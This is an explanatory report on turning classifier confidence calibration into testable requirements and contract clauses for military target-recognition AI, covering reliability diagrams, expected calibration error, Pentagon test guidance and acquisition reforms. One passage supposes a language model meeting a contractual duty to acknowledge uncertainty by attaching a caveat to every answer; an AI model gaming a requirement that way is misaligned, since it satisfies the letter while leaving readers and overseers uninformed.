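# Writing calibration acceptance criteria into military AI requirements and contracts

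## What calibrated confidence is, and how a requirement becomes a contract test

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. In military use, the input is often an image or a radar return, and the classes might be tank, truck and bus. A classifier built by machine learning usually also outputs a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that engineers present as the probability that its answer is right. The classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often its answers are correct, so that about 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are right. Soldiers and analysts act on the score as well as the answer, so a wrong score can do damage even when the answers are good. A program office is the government team that buys a system, writes its specification and accepts delivery. It can hold a contractor to calibration only if someone has turned calibration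 into a requirement that a test can check.

### Why a confidence score need not be a probability

A typical neural network ends by computing one raw number for each class. The softmax function turns these numbers into scores by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The scores are always positive and add up to 1, so they have the form of probabilities, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that they match how often the network is correct.

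Suppose the raw numbers for tank, truck and bus are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns them into confidence scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the raw numbers double to 4, 2 and 0, the scores become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The classes keep the same order and the answer is still "tank", but confidence in it has risen by 20 percentage points with no new information about the vehicle. Only a comparison with images whose true class is known can show which score is closer to how often the classifier is right.

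In practice the scores tend to be too high. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the usual explanation: a large model can memorise its training images and push its scores on them towards 1, then give similarly high scores to new images, on which it is less accurate. But Lane also reports that Bai and colleagues showed that logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is inherently overconfident, even with plentiful data and few parameters. Minderer and colleagues, Lane adds, found that a model's structure matters more than its size, and that some newer networks were among the best calibrated. So a program office has to measure calibration, because it cannot infer it from the kind of model a contractor proposes.

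### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so a score of 0.7 on one image is 0.3 too low if the answer is right and 0.7 too high if it is wrong. In Lane's example of perfect calibration, ten answers each have a score of 0.7 and seven of them are correct. In general, a classifier is calibrated if, for every score c, an answer with score c has probability c of being correct.

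Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, regardless of their confidence scores. For example, classifiers A and B label the same 1,000 vehicle images and give identical answers, 800 of them correct, but their confidence scores differ.

| Answers | Correct | Observed accuracy | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 225 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
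| 200 | 100 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 0.80 (average) | 0.94 (average) |

A is calibrated. B is overconfident in every row, and worst where its answers are weakest. A requirement for 80% accuracy would pass both.

B's fault is also easy to fix if someone finds it. An engineer with enough labelled images could replace each 0.99 with 0.95, each 0.95 with 0.75 and each 0.80 with 0.50, and B would then match A. Adjusting a trained classifier's scores with labelled data in this way is called recalibration. Lane describes its aim as inverting the curve that relates confidence to accuracy, and adds that real techniques do this imperfectly.

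### How to read a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots observed accuracy (vertical axis) against stated confidence (horizontal axis). Real scores rarely repeat exactly, so the analyst groups the answers into confidence bands, such as 0.90 to 1.00, and plots one point for each band. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. A's three points lie on the diagonal, while B's are 4, 20 and 30 percentage points below it at scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80.

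Two details of how the plot is drawn affect what a reader concludes. The first is where each point sits within its band. Some analysts place it at the centre, which misleads when most of the scores are near one end, so Lane recommends using the band's average score instead. The second is the error bar. Lane simulated 500 labelled answers from a known curve and sorted them into ten bands. The plot had roughly the right shape, with the widest uncertainty for scores near 0.5. The standard error of an observed accuracy p from n answers is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For the 300 answers in B's middle row it is 2.5 points, so a gap of 20 points is clearly real. With only 20 answers in that row, the standard error would be nearly 10 points and the same gap would be only weak evidence.

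A point on the diagonal can also hide calibration errors, because a band mixes different kinds of image. If a classifier scores equal numbers of tanks and trucks at 0.90, and is right on 82% of the tanks and 98% of the trucks, its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence. Lane describes a variant, the grouping diagram, that splits each band into two groups chosen to make their accuracies as different as possible. This diagram needs data about the inputs, which some delivered systems do not output.

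The same cancelling explains why researchers use three definitions of calibration for classifiers with more than two classes. Confidence calibration covers only the score of the top answer. Class-wise calibration requires the scores for each class to match the frequency of that class, so scores that are too high for tanks cannot offset scores that are too low for trucks. Multiclass calibration requires the entire list of scores to be right jointly. Lane notes that this strictest definition can matter in safety-critical work, where the right action depends on the less likely outcomes as well as the most likely one. For example, a score of 0.7 for "tank" should be handled differently if the other 0.3 is for "bus" than if it is for another armoured vehicle.

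### What people do with the score

Aided target recognition software finds and classifies possible targets in sensor data and presents them to a human operator. Its confidence score affects the operator's work at several points, and a wrong score has different consequences at each.

In cueing, the software marks objects for the operator to look at, usually those whose score passes a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, classifier A marks 500 of the 1,000 images and gets 25 of them wrong. Classifier B marks 800 and gets 100 wrong, but if its scores were calibrated, it would get only about 20 wrong. An underconfident classifier has the opposite problem, because some of its correct answers score below the threshold and the operator may never look at them.

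Miscalibration does less harm when scores are used only to rank one classifier's images. An analyst who works down a list from the highest score sees the images in the same order from A and from B, because B's scores are inflated but still ordered. The harm appears when a program merges lists from different classifiers. An image that B scores at 0.95, but has only a 75% chance of classifying correctly, goes above one that a calibrated classifier on another sensor scores at 0.90. Lane names combining outputs from several systems as one of the main reasons to care about calibration.

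A commander deciding whether to fire or commit another scarce asset weighs the gain from a correct identification against the harm from a mistaken one. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains 1 unit and acting on a wrong one loses 9. Acting produces an average gain when p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × 9, that is, when the probability p of being right exceeds 0.9. A commander who applies that rule to A's scores acts 500 times, for a net gain of 475 − 25 × 9 = 250 units. Applying the same rule to B's scores leads to 800 actions and a net loss of 200 units (700 − 100 × 9 = −200), although B's scores would have led the commander to expect a gain of 600. Both classifiers are equally accurate and the decision rule is sound, so the difference comes entirely from the scores.

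These numbers are invented, and an experienced crew would probably learn to distrust B. But if the crew has to guess how much to discount each score, the scores are much less useful.

### Two meanings of "threshold"

The 0.90 in those examples is a decision threshold, the confidence at which an operator or a system acts on the classifier's answer. People who write military requirements use "threshold" to mean the minimum acceptable value of a performance measure, which they pair with an objective, the better value they hope for. Here, "requirement threshold" refers to that minimum.

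Both kinds of threshold can occur in one sentence, as in this invented requirement: "Of answers with confidence of 0.90 or above, at least 92% shall be correct (threshold), 97% (objective)." The decision threshold is 0.90 and the requirement threshold is 92%. Classifier A gets 95% of those answers right, so it meets the requirement threshold but misses the objective. Classifier B gets 700 of 800 right, or 87.5%, and fails the requirement.

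A unit in the field may change its decision threshold to suit the mission, but changing the requirement threshold requires the agreement of whoever approved the requirement and, once there is a contract, a contract modification. If a unit lowers its decision threshold from 0.90 to 0.70, it begins to act on answers that the sentence above does not cover, and the acceptance test provides no evidence about them.

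### From capability document to acceptance test

A requirement passes through several documents before anyone tests it, and it can be dropped at each step. The first is a capability document, in which a military service's requirements staff state, on behalf of the eventual users, what the force must be able to do. For an aided target recognition system, the document might require that a crew be able to identify threat vehicles at a given range by day and night, and to rely on the confidence display when deciding what to engage. Independent operational testers later check whether ordinary crews can do this in realistic conditions.

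Engineers in the program office translate that document into a system specification, often after showing drafts to industry. They have to turn "can rely on the confidence display" into a measure, a number and a set of operating conditions, meaning stated combinations of target, sensor and environment. Military specifications conventionally pair each requirement with a verification method, and government developmental testers work alongside the contractor's testers to check whether the system meets the requirements. Government testers should be involved well before there is a system to test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) asks testers to help requirements writers ensure that a requirement is testable in principle and that a workable test program for it is possible. A calibration requirement can meet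 the first condition but not the second. For example, the accuracy of answers scored above 0.99 in fog is easy to define, but collecting enough such answers to measure it may be beyond any budget.

The specification becomes binding when a contracting officer, the official with authority to sign and change contracts for the government, incorporates it into the contract along with the terms for inspection, delivery and payment. A requirement that appears only in the capability document does not bind the supplier. A clause saying only that the classifier "shall be calibrated" helps little, because Lane counts 82 major measures of calibration and a contractor could fairly choose the most favorable one. Lane also notes that with a large enough sample, a statistical test will reject perfect calibration for any real classifier, so the clause needs a tolerance as well as a measure.

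The last step is the acceptance test. The contractor commonly drafts the procedure, and the government approves it and either witnesses the test or runs it on its own data. The contracting officer, or someone with delegated authority, then accepts or rejects the delivery. Acceptance of a classifier applies to one trained version. The same guidebook lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons test teams struggle to generalise from particular tests, and a retrained model may produce quite different scores, so the contract must also specify when the supplier has to repeat the test.

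### Who sets requirements in the United States now

Much published guidance on military requirements assumes the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), under which a council of the services' vice chiefs reviewed and validated capability documents. The Defense Department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, has ordered the end of that system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy Steve Feinberg issued the order on 20 August 2025, returning requirements to the services after 22 years. The published copy of the memo, the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), is stamped 7 November.

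Under the memo, each service determines its own requirements. The Joint Staff had 120 days to rescind the JCIDS instructions and manuals. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council stops validating the services' documents as far as the law permits and instead ranks the joint force's main operational problems once a year. A capability document now counts as a joint performance requirement only if the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs signs a memo citing the legal basis. The Joint Staff must rule on such a document within 15 days and returns all others to the service without action. A new board matches money to the ranked problems, and a new engineering activity works with industry on solutions and runs experiments.

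No single manual has replaced JCIDS, so an office buying a classifier has to follow its own service's rules, which have been changing. Feinberg and Hegseth told the services to review their processes, allow more trade-offs of performance for speed or cost, and make room for buying existing products before building new ones. A classifier bought as an existing product arrives already trained, on data the government may never have seen, which makes a calibration test at delivery more valuable. Their memo does not change who writes a system specification or who accepts a delivery, so the later steps of the path still apply.

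The rules for running programs have changed as well. On 8 April 2026, the department changed the instruction that governs its several routes for buying systems, according to *New DoWI 5000.02 incorporated into Modernization Process Model v26.04.17* (2026) from AFACPO, the office that maintains the Air Force's acquisition process model. The supervisors of program managers have new titles and wider powers. Hegseth announced in November 2025 that program executive offices would become portfolio acquisition executives, with authority running directly from the program manager to the executive (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). The Air Force made the switch on 4 July 2026 and delegated to the new executives most decisions on whether a program may enter its next phase, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition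 Executives (PAEs)* (2026).

The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* also gives these executives authority to "quickly adjust system features" to deliver on time and under budget. A calibration requirement is easy to relax because the system still runs and its accuracy figure does not change. A program manager who wants to keep the requirement when the schedule slips will have to show the executive how wrong confidence scores would harm the crews who act on them.

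## What Pentagon test guidance and contract language ask for

A program office writing a calibration requirement will usually look for official wording to borrow. The Pentagon's documents on testing and buying AI use the words "calibrated", "confidence" and "uncertainty", but mostly to describe how far soldiers rely on a machine or how a chatbot should phrase an answer. A classifier could score well on the measures these documents list even if its confidence scores were badly wrong.

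### The listed measures ignore the size of the score

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI has the fullest list of measures. It starts with four counts that testers make for each class. Suppose 40 of 100 images show a tank, and the software labels 36 images "tank", 30 of them correctly. It has 30 true positives, 6 false positives, 10 false negatives (the tanks it missed) and 54 true negatives. Its accuracy is 84%. Its precision, the share of "tank" labels that are right, is 83%, and its recall, the share of real tanks that it found, is 75%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the Fowlkes-Mallows index is their geometric mean. Both are 0.79 here.

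The guidebook warns about most of these. Software that always predicts no terrorist attack would be almost perfectly accurate but useless. F1 and Fowlkes-Mallows stay the same if precision and recall swap values, but a crew with few missiles left may care a great deal which is higher. With several classes, there are two ways to average. If the software is right on 90 of its 100 "tank" labels and 5 of its 10 "bus" labels, the macro-average precision (the mean of 90% and 50%) is 70%, while the micro-average (95 right out of 110) is 86%. A contract that required "precision of at least 80%" or limited class-wise calibration error without specifying how to average could lead to a dispute at delivery.

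None of these figures depends on how high the confidence scores are, so classifiers A and B from the earlier example, which differ only in their scores, get the same result on every one.

The list also includes the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which makes some use of scores. It usually plots the share of positives that a classifier catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, as the cut-off moves. Only the order of the scores affects the curve. A reader can check this on A and B by counting each right answer as a positive and each wrong one as a negative, and keeping the answers that score at or above a cut-off.

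| Cut-off for A | Cut-off for B | Right answers kept (of 800) | Wrong answers kept (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 475 (59%) | 25 (12.5%) |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 700 (87.5%) | 100 (50%) |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 800 (100%) | 200 (100%) |

Classifiers A and B have the same curve, and a tester who worked through the guidebook's whole list for classifiers would score them the same on every item.

Cross-entropy loss, which appears elsewhere in the guidebook, would separate A from B. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a classifier gave to what happened, so a wrong answer scored 0.99 has a loss of 4.6 and a wrong answer scored 0.80 has a loss of 1.6. Applied to whether each answer was right, it averages 0.41 for A and 0.54 for B. The guidebook lists it with the measures for models that predict numbers, and mentions it again as a generic training target that will rarely suit a mission.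 Cross-entropy loss also combines accuracy and calibration, so a program office could not tell from a missed limit which of the two had fallen short.

There is a reasonable case for a short list of metrics, because accuracy, precision and recall are easy to explain to a commander, and a tester can estimate them with fewer labelled images than a band-by-band check of the scores would take. An office can also partly check calibration by measuring precision, which testers already accept, only on answers at or above the decision threshold, as the invented 92% requirement did. That would catch B, but it would pass a badly underconfident classifier.

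### "Calibrated trust" is a property of the crew

The guidebook's executive summary lists "calibrated trust" among the things testers should examine early. In the guidebook's account of the testing frameworks of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, a warfighter's trust is properly calibrated when reliance on the system matches the system's performance. Testers are supposed to measure trust across operational conditions and compare it with the system's performance in each.

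Either a crew's trust or the system's scores can be well calibrated without the other. A crew that has worked with classifier B for months may learn that 0.95 on the display means about three chances in four and act accordingly, so its trust is well calibrated although the scores are not. A new crew may distrust classifier A for no good reason, even though its scores are well calibrated. A system can therefore pass a test of trust while its scores are wrong. It may later fail the same test, because retraining can shift the scores, and the discount that a crew learned on one version may be wrong for the next.

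Testing trust is still worthwhile, because a calibrated score doesn't help if soldiers misread it or stop looking at it when they are busy. The CDAO's list includes measuring, in operational testing, whether users can understand the information they get during realistic spikes in workload. But there is good reason to keep the trust and calibration tests separate in a contract, because the contractor controls the scores while the government controls much of the crew's training.

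Another entry on the same list, "objectivity", comes closer to addressing calibration of the score. Under it, testers should compare the accuracy and uncertainty of the information provided with what warfighters need, across operational conditions. The entry does not specify a measure, but a reliability diagram for each condition would be a natural way to do this. The CDAO's April 2024 framework for testing models includes the question of whether a model's uncertainty is properly calibrated. An office that copied that question into a specification would still have to add a measure, a tolerance and a list of operating conditions.

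Some system designs use the score as a safety control. In runtime assurance, a decision module monitors a machine-learning model and switches to a simpler, more dependable alternative, which may be a human operator, when the model appears unreliable on the current input. The module might check whether the input lies outside the range of the training data or whether a tiny change to the input would flip the output. The Department of Defense wants testers to verify that the module can reliably tell, in real time, when the model is dependable.

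A program might use the confidence score for this job, since the model already produces it, and switch to the alternative whenever the score drops below 0.70. With A, the system would switch on the 200 images that A gets right only half the time. With B, it would never switch, because B's lowest score is 0.80. An office that allows this design needs a calibration requirement even if no soldier ever sees the score.

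### Incentives, and a requirement that outlives the design

The guidebook warns that model specifications and contractor incentives often fail to match the mission. Its example is a detector that samples the air for chemical agents. If the contract rewards a high probability of detection, training will penalize missed attacks heavily, and the detector may do what the contract rewards but raise so many false alarms that nobody can use it.

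By the same reasoning, a contract that pays for accuracy gives the contractor no reason to spend time and labelled images on recalibration. It may even discourage recalibration, because labelled military images are scarce and any set aside to adjust the scores can't be used for training. Testers should therefore find out what the developers are trying to maximise, and tell the program manager if it doesn't match the mission. According to the guidebook, the wrong metric "can be more harmful than using no metric at all".

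According to the guidebook, many machine-learning models can fail at scattered points well inside the range where they are supposed to work, rather than getting worse smoothly as conditions move away from those in training. Conventional test designs assume smooth behaviour between the tested points, so they tend to make such systems look more predictable than they are. The guidebook recommends characterising average and worst-case performance separately, perhaps with different methods, including tests in which each result guides the search for the next failure. It doesn't apply this to confidence scores, but the same reasoning holds for them. A score that is right on average across all weather may still be badly wrong in fog, so an office that needs reliable scores in fog has to require a test in those conditions.

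The guidebook also says that whether to use AI, and which kind, are design choices and "not system requirements". A capability document should therefore leave the method open, except where only AI can currently do the job, as with rapid automated translation. A calibration requirement can leave the method open too, without assuming a classifier with a softmax output, if the office attaches it to any probability or confidence figure that the system shows to an operator or passes to another system. A contractor who replaced a neural network with hand-written rules halfway through development would then still have to supply a trustworthy number, and a contractor who offered no number would have to explain how the crew is supposed to judge a doubtful answer.

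### Paying for access to the scores

To compute calibration, a tester needs the score, the answer and the true class for every item, not just a summary report. The government may have no right to the scores and answers unless the contract provides it. According to the guidebook, the government cannot query the model in some systems separately from the equipment around it. If the display then shows only "tank", or reduces the score to a green, amber or red light, testers never see the score itself. Requiring the system to record the score with each answer costs little at the design stage, but adding this later is likely to be expensive because it means changing fielded software.

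The Department of Defense points out that much standard contract language predates the recent growth of machine learning, so default wording on "data" may not cover the data used to train and test a model, and default wording on "software" may not cover the model itself. Contracts under the main federal and defense acquisition regulations also carry a presumption that the government will generally not pay for data. Agreements outside those regulations leave more room to negotiate. Under both, testers have to explain early what access to data and models is worth, because someone will weigh that value against the price.

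The guidebook also gives a reason not to fix calibration criteria too early. Machine-learning developers try several models and kinds of data before one works, and evaluation criteria in an early request for proposals can hinder this. For exploratory research contracts, the guidebook favours flexibility over precise performance standards. This is a sensible objection to putting a calibration threshold in the first solicitation, when nobody knows what is achievable in the relevant operating conditions. It is a weaker objection to asking for calibration results, because an office could require the contractor to deliver scores and reliability diagrams from the first prototype onward and set the threshold after seeing them.

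### The manual for operational testers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. Unlike a guidebook, a manual can impose duties. This one concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as most target classifiers do. It does not currently cover generative AI, such as large language models.

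The manual requires a program's test strategy to include "model metrics such as accuracy, precision, and recall" but names no calibration measure. The word "confidence" appears in its list of human factors, where it means the soldier's confidence in the machine. Testers must evaluate whether there is confidence between the user and the system and whether the user can interpret the system's decisions.

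The test strategy must also describe how the program will derive further metrics and tailor them to its system and mission. An office that wants calibration tested can include it there without asking for an exception. It has to do so early, because under the manual developers may repeat training until the model reaches the metrics the program defined during requirements management. If calibration isn't among them, training can stop once the accuracy figures are good enough.

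The manual's rules about data matter even more for calibration than its list of metrics. It distinguishes training data, validation data for tuning, a test set that developers and testers share, and an independent test set that only the testers hold and that has no items in common with the others. Recalibration needs labelled data that the model has not trained on. A contractor could in good faith use the shared test set for this, and the model would then have a nearly flawless reliability diagram on that set. The diagram would be weak evidence of calibration on other data, so acceptance tests of calibration should use the independent set.

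That set must contain new kinds of example as well as familiar ones, and the proportions affect the result. Suppose a classifier's answers scored 0.90 are right 92% of the time on familiar images and 60% of the time on unfamiliar ones. If the test set has nine familiar images for every unfamiliar one, 88.8% of those answers are right and the classifier looks nearly calibrated. If it has equal numbers of each, only 76% are right and the same classifier looks badly overconfident. Unless the office fixes the mixture before the test or judges the two kinds of image separately, the contractor will have a fair complaint about the result.

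The Department of Defense also directs test organisations to work with the program manager on contract terms that secure access to training and validation data, the trained models and the developer's methods, in enough detail to check the developer's own performance results. After fielding, the program needs a monitoring plan that identifies changes in design or environment that may call for more testing. Test organisations must support this monitoring, including ways to return to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem.

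Autonomous systems have separate guidance, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers integrated systems that act physically in the world, such as uncrewed vehicles. It excludes human decision aids that do not physically act, and automation of single tasks in systems that people operate. A target-recognition classifier would fall within its scope if it steered an uncrewed vehicle, but not if it advised a tank crew through a display. The guidebook lists as a challenge that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often subjective, untestable or poorly defined, a problem shared by requirements that say only that a system "shall be calibrated". Because the department has been rewriting its acquisition rules, an office should confirm that the manual and both guidebooks are current before citing them in a contract.

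### A contract precedent from large language models

In October 2026 the Pentagon addressed uncertainty in contract language, though for a different kind of AI, large language models. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports a memo of 20 October from John Tenaglia, the department's principal director for pricing, contracting and acquisition policy. The memo implements a 2025 executive order on "woke AI" and a White House budget office memo that followed. Much of the order concerns political neutrality, but it also requires large language models bought by federal agencies to give truthful answers and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

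The memo has three attachments: a form on which the office that needs the system chooses how much documentation to demand, standard solicitation wording that tells vendors what to submit, and wording for the contract itself. Compliance with the order is mandatory, but the services may tailor the language to the risk and context of each purchase.

The enforcement terms are the useful part for anyone drafting a calibration clause. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output appears to break the rules. The department intends compliance to be a material requirement of the contract, which gives it grounds to act under the contract when a vendor fails to make a required correction. The guidance also covers subcontractors who help provide the AI. Officials may also ask for documentation of the model, a way to report bad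 outputs and, depending on the risk, information about training and evaluations.

Neither Harper nor MeriTalk reports any numerical limit, including a rate at which a model must acknowledge uncertainty. A model could largely meet that duty by attaching a caveat to every answer, even those it nearly always gets right, and readers would learn nothing from the caveats. A clause for a classifier would have the same fault if it required a confidence score to be displayed but didn't require the score to be accurate.

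The complaint procedure also fits calibration badly, because it starts from a particular output. A user can point to a sentence that looks partisan or false, but one wrong answer from a classifier proves nothing about its calibration, so the notice in a calibration clause would have to rest on many answers collected in the field. The written notice, response deadline, duty on subcontractors and status as a material term could otherwise carry over almost unchanged, though the length of the deadline needs thought. Fifteen business days may be tolerable for an office chatbot, but a crew in combat would need to know on the first day whether to go back to the previous version or turn the score off.

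### When officials waive the test

All of this depends on someone running the test. *DoD Manual 5000.101* allows the Department of Defense's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to approve exceptions and procedural deviations for systems on the department's test oversight list. The department's January 2026 AI strategy also lets officials waive test requirements.

The argument for waivers is mostly about time. Machine-learning schedules are uncertain because developers cannot know in advance how many rounds of training they will need, and a program that misses its slot at a test range may wait a long time for another. Meanwhile, soldiers go without a tool that might help them even if its scores are a little off. Supporters can add that a cautious rollout, first to a few units and with monitoring, produces evidence from real use that a laboratory test does not. The CDAO's guidance recommends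 fielding in phases to reduce risk, but as part of a test program, not as a replacement for one.

This argument is weaker for calibration because monitoring in the field may never detect the fault. Testers usually look for drift by comparing the inputs a model receives with the data used to develop it, which they can do without knowing whether any answer was right. To measure calibration error, however, they need to know what each vehicle really was, and there may be no way to find out after an engagement or once the vehicle has driven off. The confirmed cases are also unlikely to be typical, since crews tend to follow up the answers they acted on. A range or a labelled image collection provides the correct answer for every item, so the test before fielding may be the only good measurement anyone makes.

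Officials could instead grant a narrower waiver that shortens or postpones the operational test but keeps a calibration check on the independent data, which needs no range time if the images already exist. Waiving a procedure in department policy does not release the contractor from a test that the contract requires. To drop that test, the contracting officer would have to decide either to modify the contract or to accept the delivery without running the test.

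## A limit on average calibration error, worked on a vehicle classifier

A program office that wants to hold a contractor to calibration will probably start with a clause such as "Expected calibration error shall not exceed 0.05." The clause names a measure and a tolerance, and a tester who has the classifier's scores, its answers and the true classes can check it in seconds. But even if nobody waives the test, a classifier can pass it and still be badly miscalibrated at the scores on which a crew acts.

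This example uses an imaginary classifier and invented test results. The classifier sorts images from a drone's camera into 20 classes, including tank, launcher (a truck that carries missiles), truck, bus and decoy (an inflatable copy of a real vehicle). The unit's rules allow a crew to pass a target to the artillery based only on the classifier's output if the confidence score is 0.95 or higher, so the decision threshold is 0.95. The acceptance test produces 10,000 predictions.

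### Computing the error band by band

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces a reliability diagram to one number. The tester sorts the answers into confidence bands and finds each band's gap, which is the difference between its accuracy and its average confidence, ignoring the sign. The tester then multiplies each gap by the band's share of all answers and adds up the results:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

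Here n is the number of answers in a band, N is the number in the whole test, and the sum runs over the bands. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which Lane credits with the recent surge of interest in calibration, used ECE as its main measure.

Version 1 of the imaginary classifier gives these results:

| Confidence band | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
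|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.0010 |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 1,600 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.0016 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 2,500 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 3,000 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.0030 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1,500 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.0015 |
| 0.95 and above | 400 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.0068 |
| All | 10,000 | | | | 0.0164 |

The five lower bands hold 9,600 answers and add 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0096 to the ECE. The top band adds 0.04 × 0.17 = 0.0068. The total is 0.0164, about a third of the limit, so version 1 passes.

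The crew acts only on the top band. The 400 scores in that band average 0.97, so 12 of the answers should be wrong, but 80 are. With the payoffs used earlier (1 unit gained for a right answer, 9 lost for a wrong one), the crew would expect to gain 280 units from these answers but would lose 400.

Decoys are one plausible reason a classifier could do worse at 0.97 confidence than at 0.93. A clean inflatable tank may look more like the tanks in the training images than a real tank covered in mud and netting does, so the classifier would give the decoy a higher confidence score.

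### Why a small band barely counts

The classifier would still pass if all 400 answers in the top band were wrong. The band's gap would be 0.97, it would add 0.0388 to the ECE, and the total ECE would be 0.0484.

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives a general rule that explains this. It proposes cutoff calibration error, which is the largest net error in any range of scores, measured as a share of all answers in the test. A limit on that measure allows the average gap within a range to be as large as the limit divided by the range's share of the answers. The same arithmetic applies to a confidence band under ECE. A limit of 0.05 allows a gap of 0.10 in a band with half the answers. If the band has only 4% of them, the allowed gap is 1.25, so the limit has no effect because a gap cannot exceed 1.

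Tightening the limit doesn't solve the problem. To hold a 4% band to a gap of 0.05, the office would have to set the ECE limit at 0.002. Version 1's lower bands alone add nearly five times that to the ECE, although each is only one percentage point off, so the office would be rejecting classifiers for errors that no crew could notice.

The masking is milder when most answers have high scores. In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) examined a standard image network on a public set of small photographs in ten classes, and nearly 92% of the network's answers scored 0.9 or above. An ECE limit of 0.05 would hold a band that large to a gap of about 0.054, while the lower bands would hardly affect the ECE. An office can't assume that its own classifier's scores will be this concentrated, since images of distant or half-hidden vehicles are likely to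 spread them out.

Rossellini and colleagues give a mathematical defence of ECE. They consider someone who acts whenever the score reaches a decision threshold. Acting wrongly incurs a loss equal to the threshold, and wrongly failing to act incurs a loss of 1 minus the threshold, so at 0.95 the losses are 0.95 and 0.05. They show that reinterpreting the scores in the best possible way would reduce this person's average loss by at most the ECE. A low ECE therefore limits the average loss from taking the scores at face value.

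For version 1, acting on the top band gives a loss of 80 × 0.95 = 76, and ignoring it would give a loss of 320 × 0.05 = 16, so the avoidable loss is 60. That averages 0.006 per answer over all 10,000 answers, which is well inside the guarantee, but 0.15 over the 400 answers on which the crew acted. The theorem is sound, but its average includes the 9,600 answers on which the crew did nothing.

### Errors that cancel between classes

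Suppose the contractor fixes the decoy problem and delivers version 2. The lower bands are unchanged. The top band again has 400 answers, all with a score of 0.95, and 380 of them are right. The gap is zero, and the ECE falls to 0.0096. All of the answers in the top band are "tank" or "launcher", and a tester who separates them finds this:

| Answer | Number at 0.95 | Right | Accuracy | Wrong answers promised | Wrong answers found |
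|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 300 | 297 | 0.99 | 15 | 3 |
| Launcher | 100 | 83 | 0.83 | 5 | 17 |
| Both | 400 | 380 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |

The classifier is underconfident by 0.04 on tanks and overconfident by 0.12 on launchers. It gives three times as many tank answers as launcher answers, so the two errors cancel exactly. The crew expects a net gain of 200 units from the band and gets 200, but it gains 270 on tanks and loses 70 on launchers. The crew would do better to ignore every "launcher" answer, and neither the ECE nor the reliability diagram shows this.

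Gupta and Ramdas trace the problem to a mismatch: the classifier reports a class with a score, but ordinary ECE pools all answers with the same score, whatever their class. A crew that sees "launcher, 0.95" needs to know how often that particular message is right. In one of their examples, two equally common types of patient get different diagnoses, both with a confidence of 0.6. One diagnosis is right 20% of the time and the other is always right. Overall accuracy is 60%, so the ECE is zero, but the score is off by 0.4 for every patient.

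They propose computing the gap separately for each predicted class within each band, and call the result top-label calibration error. The name can cause confusion in a contract, because Lane and others use "top-label calibration" to mean ordinary confidence calibration.

The same cancelling happens in real networks. In the ten-class test above, answers in the band from 0.5 to 0.6 had an average confidence of 0.545 and were right almost exactly that often. Within that band, the answers naming one class were right about 20% of the time, and those naming another about 90%. In the top band, 0.9 and above, confidence and accuracy differed by about 0.01 overall but by about 0.05 for a class that made up roughly 8% of the test. Across the four networks that Gupta and Ramdas tested, separating the classes often gave an error two to three times the ordinary ECE.

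Opposite errors can also go unnoticed when they fall in groups that no one has labelled. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, trained a model to group inputs on which a classifier's scores were wrong in the same direction, without specifying the groups in advance. They tested it on 12 language models and four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 model-benchmark pairs, the worse of the two groups (overconfident or underconfident) had a calibration error at least 0.06 higher than the overall figure. On average, that group contained 41% of the test items. In one case the groups didn't match the benchmark's own division of its data.

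These were language models answering text questions, and the size of the effect may well differ for vehicle images. But a vehicle classifier could be overconfident on tanks in woodland and underconfident on tanks in the open, and a tester who split the results only into tanks and launchers would miss it.

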